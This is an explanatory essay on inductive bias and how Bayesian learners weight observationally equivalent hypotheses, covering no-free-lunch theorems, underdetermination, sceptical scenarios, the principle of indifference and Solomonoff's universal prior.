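# Inductive bias and how learned predictors weight equally predictive hypotheses about the world

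## The basic ideas of hypothesis, prior and inductive bias

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit its data equally well. A learner is anything that draws general conclusions from particular observations, such as a scientist, a statistical method or a neural network. Every learner needs an inductive bias, because a finite set of observations always fits more than one general rule.

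The numbers 2, 4, 8, for example, fit more than one rule. If each number is double the last, the next is 16. But 2, 4 and 8 are also the most regions into which one, two and three circles can divide the plane, and with four circles the most is 14. MathWorld's *Plane Division by Circles* gives the general formula, n² − n + 2 regions for n circles, and OEIS's *A014206*, an entry in the standard online catalogue of integer sequences, lists the continuation as 14, 22, 32. Someone who has seen only 2, 4, 8 and answers "16" is relying on something besides the numbers. Philosophers of induction, theorists of prediction and machine-learning researchers have all tried to determine what that is and whether anything justifies it.

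### Hypotheses, predictors and planners

A hypothesis is a possible explanation of how the observations came about. Doubling is one hypothesis about the sequence, and the circle rule is another. They are observationally equivalent over the first three terms, meaning that they assign the same probability to every possible observation in that range, but they predict different fourth terms.

A world model is a hypothesis that also specifies what would be observed after each action one might take. Suppose a barometer needle always falls before rain. One hypothesis is that low air pressure both moves the needle and brings the rain. Another is that the falling needle brings the rain. Both forecast rain equally well for someone who only watches, but they differ about what would happen if a person pushed the needle down by hand.

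*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) formally defines a predictor for sequences of zeros and ones as a function that takes any finite sequence and returns a probability for each possible next digit. The definition doesn't include goals or actions. A planner uses a world model to predict the result of each available action, then takes the action whose predicted result scores best. A planner whose goal is rain will push the barometer's needle if it relies on the second account of the barometer, but not if it relies on the first.

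### Bayes' rule

The prior is the set of weights that a learner gives to hypotheses before taking the data into account. Bayes' rule fixes how those weights should change. For two hypotheses A and B and data D, it reads:

P(A | D) / P(B | D) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(D | A) / P(D | B)]

The posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under hypothesis A divided by their probability under hypothesis B.

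A third hypothesis about 2, 4, 8 is that somebody picked each number at random from the ten even numbers between 2 and 20. Random picking had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing this sequence, while doubling from 2 was certain to produce it, so the likelihood ratio is 1,000 to 1 in favour of doubling. Someone who initially thought random picking was 100 times more probable than doubling should now favour doubling by 10 to 1. The likelihood ratio between doubling and the circle rule is 1, so someone who began at 9 to 1 for doubling should stay there. If those are the only two candidates, that person should expect 16 next with probability 0.9 and 14 with probability 0.1, the same as the prior probabilities of the two rules.

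The same arithmetic works for any number of hypotheses. In the scheme that Sterkenburg describes, the learner's forecast is the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts. After each observation, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to what happened, then divides all the weights by their sum. This sum cancels in the ratio of any two weights, which leaves the odds formula above.

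A hypothesis with zero weight can never gain any, because zero times any likelihood ratio is zero. A small positive weight is much less limiting. The logarithmic loss of a forecast is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Sterkenburg shows that the total loss of the weighted average exceeds that of any single hypothesis by at most minus the logarithm of that hypothesis's starting weight. With logarithms to base two, if a hypothesis starts at 1/1,024, the learner's total loss exceeds that hypothesis's by at most ten bits, however long the sequence runs.

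### Mitchell's definition and two kinds of bias

Many learners have no explicit list of prior weights but still favour some generalisations over others, so machine learning needed a broader term than "prior". In *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning*, Gordon and desJardins (1995) quote computer scientist Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the examples. In their toy-block illustration, a learner sees a small blue cube stay put on a table and a small red sphere roll off. A learner that looks first at size and colour may conclude that small blue blocks are stable, while one that looks only at shape will conclude that cubes are. Both conclusions fit both blocks, but they give opposite predictions for a small blue sphere.

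Mitchell (1997) formalized the definition in the lecture slides for his textbook *Machine Learning*. A learner's inductive bias is any minimal set of assertions that, when added to the training data, lets one deduce every classification the learner makes.

His example is a learner that predicts on which days somebody enjoys sport. Six attributes describe each day: sky, temperature, humidity, wind, water and forecast. The learner considers only conjunctions, which are rules such as "sunny and warm" that can leave any attribute open. It is given two enjoyable days, both sunny and warm with normal humidity, which differ in wind, water and forecast. It then classes a new sunny, warm day with normal humidity as enjoyable, even though its combination of wind, water and forecast was not in the examples. The two examples do not imply this on their own, but they do if the true rule is assumed to be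 a conjunction, because any conjunction that covers both days has to leave wind, water and forecast open.

This is a restriction bias, an inductive bias that excludes some hypotheses altogether. If the person in fact enjoys any day that is sunny or windy, no conjunction expresses the rule, and no amount of data will lead the learner to it.

A preference bias ranks hypotheses without ruling any out. *Decision Tree Learning* (Mitchell, 1997) illustrates this with ID3, an algorithm that builds decision trees, which are charts of questions leading to a yes or a no. ID3 puts the question that most reduces uncertainty about the answer at the top, then repeats this step within each branch until the examples are sorted. Given 14 days of records about whether to play tennis, it builds a tree that tests the outlook, then humidity if the day is sunny or wind if it is rainy, but never temperature. A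 bigger tree that included temperature could fit the same 14 days. ID3 could express that tree, since decision trees can represent every possible classification, but its search stops before reaching it. Gordon and desJardins call this kind of bias procedural because it lies in the order in which the learner searches the hypotheses.

In Bayesian terms, a restriction bias gives some hypotheses a prior weight of zero, while a preference bias gives all of them positive but unequal weights. *Decision Tree Learning*, a set of course notes from Montana State University, describes a preference bias as generally better, though some learners have both. The arithmetic in the previous section supports this view where prediction is the only aim, because data can correct a bad ranking of hypotheses but not the exclusion of one.

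### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

The no-free-lunch theorems, which Wolpert and Schaffer published in the 1990s, show what goes wrong when we try to avoid bias by admitting every possible rule and treating them all alike.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a counting example. An unknown rule maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. The learner sees that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and must predict where 0 goes. About 288 quintillion rules fit these three examples, and exactly one in nineteen of them sends 0 to any given number in the range. A learner that starts with equal weight on every rule therefore ends with equal weight on all nineteen answers for 0. The same holds for every other number it has not seen, so it has learned nothing beyond the three examples.

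The obvious rule, which sends every number to itself, matches all three examples and sends 0 to 0. The rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taking the remainder after division by 19, also matches them but sends 0 to 9. Choosing from a small family of rules, as classical learning theory recommends, does not help, because each rule belongs to a family of the same size. The obvious rule is one of the 361 straight-line rules, and Ebtekar and colleagues construct another family of 361 that contains the cubic rule but not the obvious one.

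Past experience does not solve this problem either, because learning what kinds of rule tend to hold is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model of evolution. Each creature in a large population computes one fixed rule, and each day a test kills the creatures that answer incorrectly. If the starting population contains all rules in equal numbers, the survivors of the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

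How much follows from this is disputed. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) give the example of a learner who guesses on each of three mornings whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how the earlier mornings went. There are eight possible histories. Every method of guessing, sensible or perverse, makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in another three, and three errors in the remaining one. If all eight histories are equally probable, each method has an expected error rate of one half. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Cross-validation, the standard practice of picking the method that does best on data held back for testing, would then be no more justified than picking the method that does worst. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*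 (2020) extends the conclusion to people, so that when two scientists settle on different hypotheses by different procedures, there is no a priori basis for preferring either hypothesis.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the words "on average". Weighting all histories equally assumes that the past carries no information about the future, so the theorem describes a world in which nobody can learn anything, and it is not surprising that all methods do equally badly there. Wolpert replied that anyone who uses a particular algorithm must justify that choice, since just as many of the possible priors over learning situations favour one method as favour its rival. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that counting priors this way applies the same equal weighting to priors instead of histories, and Wolpert gives no reason for it in either case.

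They replace it with a weaker statement that needs no assumption about how probable the various situations are. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly while another algorithm does well. This establishes that every such algorithm has an inductive bias, but it does not imply that all biases are equally good.

Learning methods can also be justified in a limited way. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model or prior that the user supplies. Such a method can be proven to do well relative to whatever model it receives. Someone who really holds a given prior has every reason to update it by Bayes' rule rather than do the opposite. But the proofs do not supply the prior. A user can defend it with local knowledge of the problem, but that knowledge rests on earlier inductions with their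 own assumptions, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not claim to have stopped this regress.

### Neural networks and biases that nobody wrote down

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple connected units, and its parameters are the adjustable numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the others. (Engineers also call the parameters "weights", but these are different from the weights of hypotheses.) As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) explain in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, each setting of the parameters gives a different function, so the design of a network fixes a class of hypotheses and training searches within it. The usual search method is gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates what small change to each parameter would reduce the error on the training data and then makes those changes. Fine-tuning is further training of an already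 trained network, usually on a smaller and more specialised set of data. In-context learning is when a language model, which is a network that predicts text, picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt and continues it without any change to its parameters.

No one has to state a prior in this process, yet trained networks generalise in definite ways. Many networks are built from rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exactness at Inference* that such a network can only join straight pieces together, and that its outermost piece runs on forever. They trained small networks of this type on the curve x² between −1 and 4. The fit can be close within that range, but any such network must follow a straight line far outside it. At x = 10 the curve reaches 100, whereas a line that left the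 curve at x = 4 with the same slope as the curve at that point would reach only 64. The straightness is a restriction bias that comes from the network's design, but which straight line the network follows depends on its training.

A prior is a stated distribution that gives each hypothesis a number one can read off or calculate. An inductive bias is anything that makes a learner prefer some hypotheses that fit the data over others that also fit, whether it lies in a prior, the order of a search or the shape of a network's units. A Bayesian learner's prior is a source of inductive bias, but it also affects comparisons between hypotheses that fit unequally well. If the prior odds against a hypothesis are a thousand to one, it remains less probable than its rival even when it fits the data a hundred times better. Inferring a prior from an observed preference takes extra work.

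*In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports one way to infer a model's inductive bias from its predictions. The researchers gave language models example inputs and outputs from functions drawn from Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and its kernel controls how smooth the functions are and how quickly they vary. Each model then predicted the output for a new input. The researchers calculated how probable the model's answers would be under several families of kernel, and took the kernels that made the answers most probable as a summary of the model's bias. They repeated the comparison after fine-tuning to see whether the bias had changed. Weights on hypotheses inferred this way are implicit, meaning that the system does not store them but an observer can attribute them to it from its training or behaviour. The attribution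 is limited by the choice of candidate kernels, because even the best of them may describe the model poorly.

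## Why data cannot separate equally predictive hypotheses

Suppose someone walks past the same closed door every morning and has never tried the handle. The hypotheses that the door is locked and that it is unlocked give the same probability to everything the walker sees, so if the walker starts at 9 to 1 for "locked", the odds are still 9 to 1 after a thousand mornings.

This follows from the way Bayes' rule combines observations. For hypotheses A and B and observations o₁ to oₙ:

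P(A | o₁…oₙ) / P(B | o₁…oₙ) = [P(A) / P(B)] × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ

Each r is the likelihood ratio for one observation, given the observations before it. If A and B are observationally equivalent, every r is 1, so the product is 1 for any number of observations. This holds even if the shared predictions are uncertain. If both hypotheses give a one-in-fifty chance of meeting a colleague in the corridor, the ratio for that meeting is still 1. The decision to walk past the door adds no factor, because it depends on what the walker has seen, not on whether the door is locked.

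The walker now turns the handle, and the door opens. A locked door would open with probability 0.01, because the latch occasionally fails, and an unlocked door would open with probability 0.99. The odds on "locked" therefore become 9 × 0.01 / 0.99, or 1 to 11, and its probability falls from 0.9 to about 0.08. The prior still matters after this test, since a walker who had started at 999 to 1 would continue to favour "locked" by about 10 to 1.

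### Four ranges of agreement

Philosophers of science call a choice between theories underdetermined when evidence does not settle which one to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* distinguishes a transient form, in which the evidence at hand leaves the choice open, from a permanent form, in which all possible evidence would still leave it open. A learner that acts as well as observes can also face two intermediate cases. Two hypotheses may make the same predictions about everything the learner will observe if it keeps acting as it does now, or about the results of every experiment it could perform.

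The standard example of hypotheses that fit the data so far equally well comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction" of 1955. An object is "grue" if it is green and examined before a set date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and if the date is still in the future, each is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore both fit these observations, but they imply different colors for any emerald first examined after that date.

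Waiting will settle that disagreement, but others like it will remain. Suppose a learner gives "all emeralds are green" a weight of 1/2. It divides the rest among hypotheses that emeralds are green up to some point and blue from then on: 1/4 for blue from the first emerald, 1/8 for blue from the second, and so on. Ten green emeralds eliminate ten of these rivals, and the odds for "green" against all the rivals combined rise from even to 1,024 to 1. The odds for "green" against "blue from the twentieth" were about a million to one at the start and have not changed, so the learner's preference between those two still comes entirely from its prior. The ten emeralds have made a green twentieth more probable, but only by eliminating rivals that predicted a colour change by the tenth.

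The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that each new data point rules out infinitely many curves but leaves infinitely many that still fit. Worrall (2009), in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, credits the physicist Pierre Duhem with showing that one can always construct a rival that fits the same data as an accepted theory. *Contemporary Philosophical Perspectives on the Cosmological Constant*, a 2022 survey, treats agreement between rivals as often harmless when it is transient, because the rivals should differ in other domains that scientists can explore.

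The untried door is a case of on-policy agreement. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what one has observed, and the walker's policy never includes turning the handle. Another thousand mornings would not help, because the walker would observe something that separates the hypotheses only by acting differently or by accident, such as if the door blew open. Researchers who only record what happens can face the same problem. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, children who play violent video games are more aggressive in the playground. The games may cause the aggression, aggressive children may seek out the games, or bullying may cause both. If all three hypotheses predict the same correlation, more records of it will not separate them, but assigning games to children at random might.

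Two hypotheses can predict the same results for every experiment an agent could run. For example, a person in a soundproof, windowless room cannot find out whether it is raining outside, because no experiment they can run there has a result that rain would make more or less probable. Someone outside could tell at once, so the agreement between the hypotheses depends on where the agent is and what it can reach.

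In *Artificial Examples of Empirical Equivalence*, Acuña describes a world imagined by the mathematician Henri Poincaré, a finite flat disk that grows colder towards its edge. Measuring rods and inhabitants alike shrink with the cold. The inhabitants assume that their rods keep a constant length, so they conclude that they live on an infinite plane with a non-Euclidean geometry, in which a circle's circumference is always more than 2π times its radius. One physicist among them proposes instead that the world is finite and flat and that everything in it shrinks towards the edge. No measurement made on the disk favours either account. The philosopher John Earman found a similar case in general relativity, which permits universes with different overall shapes that even an observer who lived forever could not tell apart using evidence within reach of light signals.

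The brain in a vat is a case where two hypotheses agree on all possible observations. Suppose a machine feeds a brain exactly the signals that a body in the ordinary world would have sent, whatever the brain decides to do. The vat hypothesis and the ordinary one then give the same probability to every possible course of experience. Descartes' hypothesis of an all-powerful deceiving demon also matches the ordinary one in this way. No experience can shift the odds between such hypotheses, so any reason for preferring the ordinary world has to come from something other than a difference in predicted experience. For the vat, this holds only if the machine never fails. If it sometimes failed, the vat hypothesis would give extra probability to certain strange experiences, and having them, or going years without them, would shift the odds.

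### What Bayesian consistency guarantees

All this may seem to conflict with a well-known result that Bayesian learners approach the truth as data accumulate. Sterkenburg states it for a learner that gives positive weight to every hypothesis in a countable class, meaning one whose members can stand in a list, and that forecasts each digit of a sequence by the weighted average. Let μ be any hypothesis in the class. If μ generates the sequence, then with probability 1 the learner's forecasts converge to those of μ:

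p(next digit | digits so far) − μ(next digit | digits so far) → 0

The proof relies on a 1962 theorem by the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains it using two people who start from different priors and watch the same stream of data forever. The first person's distribution "dominates" the second's if it gives positive probability to every event that the second's does. In that case, their forecasts of the entire future become arbitrarily close, with probability 1 under the second person's distribution. A weighted average of hypotheses dominates each hypothesis in it. For example, if a hypothesis with weight 1/10 gives an event probability 0.2, the average must give that event at least 0.02.

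The theorem's conclusion is only about forecasts. Suppose hypotheses A and B both give each digit a 0.7 chance of being a one, while C gives it 0.5, and their weights are 0.09, 0.01 and 0.90. The learner's first forecast of a one is 0.52. If A is true, the weight of C approaches zero as data accumulate, and the forecast approaches 0.7. The odds between A and B stay at 9 to 1, so their weights approach 0.9 and 0.1. The same happens if B is true, so the learner ends up forecasting correctly while giving about 0.9 of its weight to A, which is false.

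Mathematically, A and B are the same probability distribution listed twice, and adding more hypotheses to the list does not separate them. Sterkenburg notes that even the class of all computable distributions, those whose probabilities a program could calculate, is countable, so a single weighted average can cover them all. Two accounts of the world that yield the same distribution would still keep their prior odds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Earman drew a similar lesson for science. When hypotheses use a richer vocabulary than the evidence, the long-run reliability of Bayesian methods is open to doubts beyond general scepticism about induction. There is more reason to worry about claims about things nobody can observe than about observable things nobody has observed yet.

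The theorem also assumes that the learner only observes. It implies that the walker will make good forecasts of future mornings on the same route. Two walkers with opposite opinions about the lock can come to agree on all those forecasts and still disagree indefinitely about what would happen if one of them turned the handle.

The theorem also does not give a date by which the forecasts will be good. If emeralds turned blue from the twentieth onward, the learner with the halving weights would assign blue a probability of only about one in a million just before it appeared. The forecasts can still eventually converge despite a single large error of this kind.

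### The argument from underdetermination

Philosophers have concluded more broadly from cases like these that evidence never justifies choosing one theory over all its rivals. The argument, as Acuña sets it out, has two premises. The first is that every theory has a rival with exactly the same observational consequences, and the second is that only entailing the evidence can justify confidence in a theory. The conclusion threatens the objectivity of science and perhaps its rationality.

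Support for the premise about rivals comes largely from W. V. O. Quine and Bas van Fraassen. Bergström's *Underdetermination of Physical Theory* quotes Quine's view that physical theories can be "logically incompatible and empirically equivalent". On one of Quine's definitions, a theory's empirical content is the set of testable generalisations it implies of the form "whenever this, that", where both parts describe something observable. Two theories with the same content are empirically equivalent, but they are real rivals only if no sentence-by-sentence reinterpretation would turn one into the other. Quine's claim was narrower than Acuña's universal premise. He conjectured that our whole system of beliefs about the world has such a rival, but denied having claimed this for every theory within it.

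Van Fraassen compares theories by their models, the structures that satisfy them, instead of by their sentences. As *On Empirical Equivalence and Duality* (2020) explains, he counts two theories as empirically equivalent if every model of one matches some model of the other in the parts that can represent measured appearances.

His best-known example is Newton's mechanics. Newton believed that absolute space exists and that the centre of the solar system is at rest in it. One could instead keep all of Newton's laws but suppose that the centre moves through absolute space at some constant velocity. Constant absolute velocity has no observable effects, so each possible velocity gives a different theory with the same predictions.

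Acuña replies that the velocity is a superfluous part of the theory. Physicists have since reformulated Newton's mechanics in a space-time where it makes no sense to ask whether a place now is the same place as one a moment ago. Absolute velocity has no meaning there, but absolute acceleration, which has observable effects, keeps its meaning. The infinitely many rivals become one theory, so there is no need to weigh them against each other. This remedy may not work everywhere. Bradley (2019), in *The Non-Equivalence of Einstein and Lorentz*, argues that it fails for two empirically equivalent theories, Einstein's special relativity and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of light, which includes an ether at rest. It would also be odd to apply the remedy to the brain in a vat, since whether other people exist is not a superfluous detail.

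Other philosophers have looked for a recipe that produces a rival to any theory, and André Kukla proposed several. Given a theory T, one can suppose that T's observable consequences are all true but T itself is false, or that the world obeys T when someone observes it and other laws when nobody does. Kyle Stanford answered that these are versions of Descartes' demon, and threaten scientific theories no more than any other belief. That is a good reason not to treat them as a special problem for science, but data still cannot change the odds between T and a demon hypothesis that predicts exactly what T predicts. It remains unproven that every theory has equally predictive rivals of a less sceptical kind. *Four theses of underdetermination of theories by observational evidence* concludes that the strongest versions of the underdetermination thesis are only conjectures.

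The premise about justification is weaker still. *Empirical Equivalence & Underdetermination* (Singh, 2022) summarises an example from geology that Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin used against it in 1991. The theory of continental drift implies that every region has undergone changes in both its climate and the magnetic alignment of its rocks. Evidence from magnetic rocks supports the theory, and through it the claim about climates, although that claim entails nothing about magnetism. A theory can also entail evidence that gives it no support. If someone believes that reading scripture brings on puberty and has a thousand boys read it from the age of 7, finding that all of them have reached puberty by 16 does not support the belief.

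Both examples can be expressed as likelihood ratios. The magnetic evidence is more probable if climates have changed than if they have not, because continental drift would explain both the evidence and the change. The scripture readers would have reached puberty anyway, so the ratio is 1. Data can therefore separate two theories that entail the same observations if the theories give some of those observations different probabilities. *Must Evidence Underdetermine Theory?* (Norton, 2003) similarly attributes the underdetermination thesis to an impoverished account of induction.

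The constant-odds result does not need the premise about justification, because it assumes that the hypotheses give the data equal probabilities, not just that they entail the same data. It also shows only that data on which the hypotheses agree do not change the odds between them. It leaves open whether a learner had good reasons for its initial odds.

### Whether equivalence lasts

Laudan and Leplin's other objection is that any finding that two theories are equivalent holds only relative to the science of its time, and later science may overturn it. Singh lists three premises for this objection: what counts as observable depends on the state of knowledge and technology; theories usually need auxiliary assumptions, about instruments for example, to yield predictions; and scientists abandon some of those assumptions and add others.

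*Background Theories and Total Science* (Magnus, 2005) uses an argument from Copernicus to show how inferences from data depend on auxiliary assumptions. Copernicus argued that the sea must be curved, since land hidden from a ship's deck can be seen from its mast. This assumes that light travels in straight lines. Sailors would see the same thing if the Earth were flat and light sagged towards the surface. Watching ships therefore cannot distinguish a round Earth with straight light from a flat Earth with sagging light, but a theory of light that scientists have tested in other ways can.

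Earman replied that Laudan and Leplin face a dilemma. If the background theory is open to dispute, they have changed the subject, because the real contest is between combinations of a theory and its background assumptions. If it is not, they are being dogmatic. Magnus thinks neither alternative is damaging, because it is legitimate to exchange an insoluble problem for a soluble one, and investigators can hold a theory of light fixed for one purpose while leaving it open to challenge on another occasion.

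Other critics accept the objection for ordinary theories but not for complete ones. Carl Hoefer and Alexander Rosenberg argue that underdetermination concerns "systems of the world", theories that account for all observations past, present and future. Such a system already contains every auxiliary assumption, so no outside knowledge remains to break a tie. Magnus answers that nobody chooses between such systems, because every actual inquiry takes some things for granted. He adds that a complete system would contain the data too, leaving nothing to test it against. Acuña concedes that a tie between two complete systems could not be broken, but points out that nobody could know a system was complete without knowing all future phenomena.

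These are strong reasons for working scientists not to worry about total sciences. They matter less for a Bayesian learner, whose odds between two equivalent hypotheses stay constant whether or not anyone recognises that they are equivalent.

A given tie may also never break. *Another Look at Empirical Equivalence and Underdetermination of Theory Choice* (Acuña and Dieks, 2013) tests Laudan and Leplin's reasoning on the theories of Lorentz and Einstein. It concludes that science has tools that may resolve such a tie, but that this does not refute the problem of underdetermination. A theory could also lose one equivalent rival and acquire another. Stanford's case for underdetermination does not require permanent equivalence. He argues that the evidence for Aristotelian, Cartesian and Newtonian mechanics in turn also supported later theories that nobody had yet thought of, and that today's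 theories are probably in the same position. A theory missing from a learner's explicit list of hypotheses has zero weight, and more data does not change that.

Laudan and Leplin's objection is strongest when the agreement between hypotheses depends on the learner's current instruments and background knowledge. In the sealed room, a microphone in the outer wall would distinguish "rain" from "no rain". Background knowledge can help with the untried door, because a caretaker's list of locked rooms is evidence about whether the door would open, even if nobody tries the handle. When hypotheses agree only on the data so far, new instruments may help, but observing the next emerald may be enough to separate them. Earman's universes are harder to separate because no instrument can collect light that never arrives, although a new physical theory might make one shape more probable than another.

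The objection does not apply to hypotheses that agree on all possible observations. Such hypotheses already agree on the readings of any future instrument and on any evidence for a new background theory, because these are possible observations too. Laudan and Leplin can reasonably doubt that a particular pair of scientific theories agrees this completely, but the perfect vat hypothesis is defined to agree with its rival on every possible observation.

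## What could justify favouring one of them

Data cannot change the odds between observationally equivalent hypotheses, so any justification for favouring one of them has to justify the prior odds. Hardly anyone thinks the brain in a vat is as probable as the ordinary world, even though a perfect vat would produce the same experiences. Philosophers have defended this preference by appealing to symmetries among the possibilities and to the quality of explanations. Theorists of prediction have tried to derive prior weights from the lengths of computer programs. Subjectivists think no prior is uniquely justified.

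### The principle of indifference

The principle of indifference assigns equal probability to possibilities when one has no reason to favour one over another. If the walker knows nothing about the door, "locked" and "unlocked" each get 1/2, because any other division seems to need a reason.

The result depends on how the walker divides the possibilities. If the walker instead gave equal weights to "locked with a key", "bolted from the inside" and "unlocked", the probability of "unlocked" would fall to 1/3. The University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 0628 Paradox* shows that the principle can also lead to a contradiction. For an object of unknown colour, "red" and "not red" get 1/2 each. The same reasoning gives 1/2 to "black" and 1/2 to "blue". Red, black and blue exclude one another, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, but here they add up to 3/2.

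Continuous quantities have no finest division, so dividing the possibilities as finely as possible can't always remove this contradiction. *Simplicity and indifference* describes van Fraassen's example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 cm. If all side lengths are equally probable, the next cube has a 1/2 chance of having a side under 1 cm. If all volumes up to 8 cubic centimetres are equally probable, the chance of that same outcome is 1/8.

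Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, accepts that some applications of the principle of indifference are wrong but argues that others are right. His example is a traveller who covers 100 miles in between one and two hours. If all times are equally probable, the chance that the trip took under an hour and a half is 1/2. If all speeds from 50 to 100 miles per hour are equally probable, it is 2/3. Huemer prefers 2/3 because the speed causally explains the time. He admits that he has no complete rule for choosing how to divide up the possibilities.

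Equal weights are also impossible on an infinite list of hypotheses, because the weights must sum to 1. The total would be infinite if every hypothesis had the same positive weight, and zero if every weight were zero. At most 1,000 hypotheses can have a weight of 1/1,000 or more, and a similar limit holds for any smaller positive weight, so the weights must eventually shrink towards zero, whatever the order of the list. Any language with a finite alphabet has only finitely many descriptions of each length, so all sufficiently long descriptions must have tiny weights. This forces a preference for short descriptions in the long run, but it doesn't determine how to rank any particular pair of hypotheses.

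### Better explanations

Explanationists hold that a hypothesis is more probable if it explains the evidence better. *Does Skepticism Presuppose Explanationism?* (Beebe, 2017) quotes Bertrand Russell's 1912 remark that life could be a dream, but that this is "a less simple hypothesis" than the common-sense one. The most common objection, from van Fraassen, is that simplicity and explanatory power make a theory more valuable to people with particular interests but give no reason to think it true.

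Beebe answers that sceptics depend on explanation too. Suppose a zoo visitor believes that the animal in a pen is a zebra. "It is a lion" conflicts with this belief but raises no serious doubt. "It is a mule cleverly disguised as a zebra" does raise serious doubt, and Beebe thinks this is because it would explain what the visitor sees. Likelihoods account for much of the difference, since a lion would not look like a zebra, but not all of it. The bare claim "it is not a zebra, but it looks exactly like one" also fits the evidence perfectly, yet it seems less troubling than the mule hypothesis. It cannot be less probable, because it is true whenever a perfectly disguised mule is in the pen. A hypothesis can therefore be a better explanation without being more probable, which supports van Fraassen's side of the dispute.

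A blunter approach is to reject sceptical hypotheses simply because they are sceptical. Vogel (1993), in *Dismissing Skeptical Possibilities*, objects that this rule only restates that the rejection is justified, without explaining why. Following the rule can also be a mistake. Vogel imagines a man called Frank who seems to wake up as a strange creature in a laboratory, then seems to wake up from that, and so on several times. Frank should perhaps suspend judgement about whether any of his experiences are genuine, but the rule would require him to reject the possibility that none are.

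Vogel's own argument for the ordinary world is that it needs fewer laws than the alternatives. *Skepticism and Spatial Objects* (Hasan, 2018) illustrates this with a hypothesis in which a computer causes all our experiences and has a file for each ordinary object. Where wind through a window would move a sheet of paper, a "wind" file activates a "paper motion" file. The experiences and the causal structure are the same, but Vogel thinks the computer needs extra laws. In real space, it is a necessary truth of geometry that one side of a triangle is shorter than the other two together. The numbers that stand for distances in the computer's files could have been anything, so it is a further, contingent fact that they follow the same rule. On this criterion, Poincaré's shrinking disk would also do worse than the infinite plane, because it needs a law that makes every material shrink by exactly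 the same proportion.

Hasan objects that a sceptic can supply the missing necessity too. Suppose a demon causes our experiences by imagining a three-dimensional world in detail. Any space the demon imagines must also obey the rule about triangles, so the sceptic needs no extra law. Kevin McCain answered on Vogel's behalf that the demon must also choose a plan and keep to it. Hasan replies that the ordinary world must likewise have a particular arrangement and stay stable, which is no less contingent. Matthew Gifford objects in *Skepticism and elegance* (2013) that Vogel ignores the difference between an object's having a property and its appearing to have it.

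Hasan's own defence of the ordinary world relies on perspective. A single law of projection accounts for how the sides of a box appear to change shape as someone walks round it. A computer that linked its "box" file to each view separately would need a different law for each. A sceptic could instead suppose that one program calculates all the views, which would make the comparison closer.

No rule of probability makes a hypothesis more probable than its rival because it has fewer laws. Adding a claim to a hypothesis can never make it more probable, but that rule does not apply here, because the computer hypothesis is a rival to the ordinary hypothesis rather than the ordinary hypothesis with a claim added.

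Huemer gets closer to a probability by applying the principle of indifference. He starts with a broad vat hypothesis, which states only that scientists are using a computer to stimulate a brain. If all possible sequences of experience are equally probable, the brain will almost certainly experience something like static. Huemer illustrated this by using a computer to produce 200 images, each made of a million randomly coloured pixels, and they all looked like the same meaningless noise. Ordinary life is still improbable if we instead give equal weight to the scientists' possible purposes and abilities, because they might prefer to give the brain pleasure or show it the future, and simulating ordinary life would require software with no noticeable bugs.

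A sceptic can respond by adding to the vat hypothesis the claim that the brain has coherent experiences like ours. Huemer replies that this only moves the improbability from the likelihood to the prior. Suppose the broad vat hypothesis and an equally broad ordinary hypothesis start out equally probable, and that the probability of coherent experience is 1/1,000 in a vat and 1/2 in the ordinary world. Having coherent experience then favours the ordinary world by 500 to 1. If both hypotheses include coherent experience from the start, this evidence no longer separates them, but their prior odds are already 500 to 1 in favour of the ordinary world.

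The argument shows how odds between equivalent hypotheses can follow from judgements about broader hypotheses that are not equivalent. But it faces the same difficulty as indifference, because the figure for the vat depends on how one divides the possible scientists or experiences. Huemer thinks that both natural divisions favour the ordinary world and that a sceptic who disagrees should produce a division that does not. His argument also covers only mechanisms that could have produced almost any experience. He would treat a rival that could explain only experiences much like ours as a serious theory, like Copernicus's, rather than a sceptical one.

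### The universal prior

To favour a hypothesis for its simplicity, we need a way to measure simplicity. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed giving more weight to sequences that short programs can print. Leonid Levin later made the proposal rigorous.

The definition uses a universal machine U, a computer that can emulate any other computer when it has the right program. It reads zeros and ones as input and prints zeros and ones that it cannot later erase. For any finite sequence x, the universal prior is:

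M_U(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p))

The sum runs over every minimal program p that makes U print a sequence beginning with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. "Minimal" means that no shorter initial part of p would do the same. If there were only two such programs, 3 and 5 bits long, M_U(x) would be 1/8 + 1/32, or 5/32. M_U(x) is also the probability that U's output would begin with x if fair coin tosses supplied its input. The learner gives the next digit a probability of M_U(x1)/M_U(x) of being a one, where x1 is x followed by a one. The probabilities for zero and one can add up to less than 1 because some programs print nothing after x.

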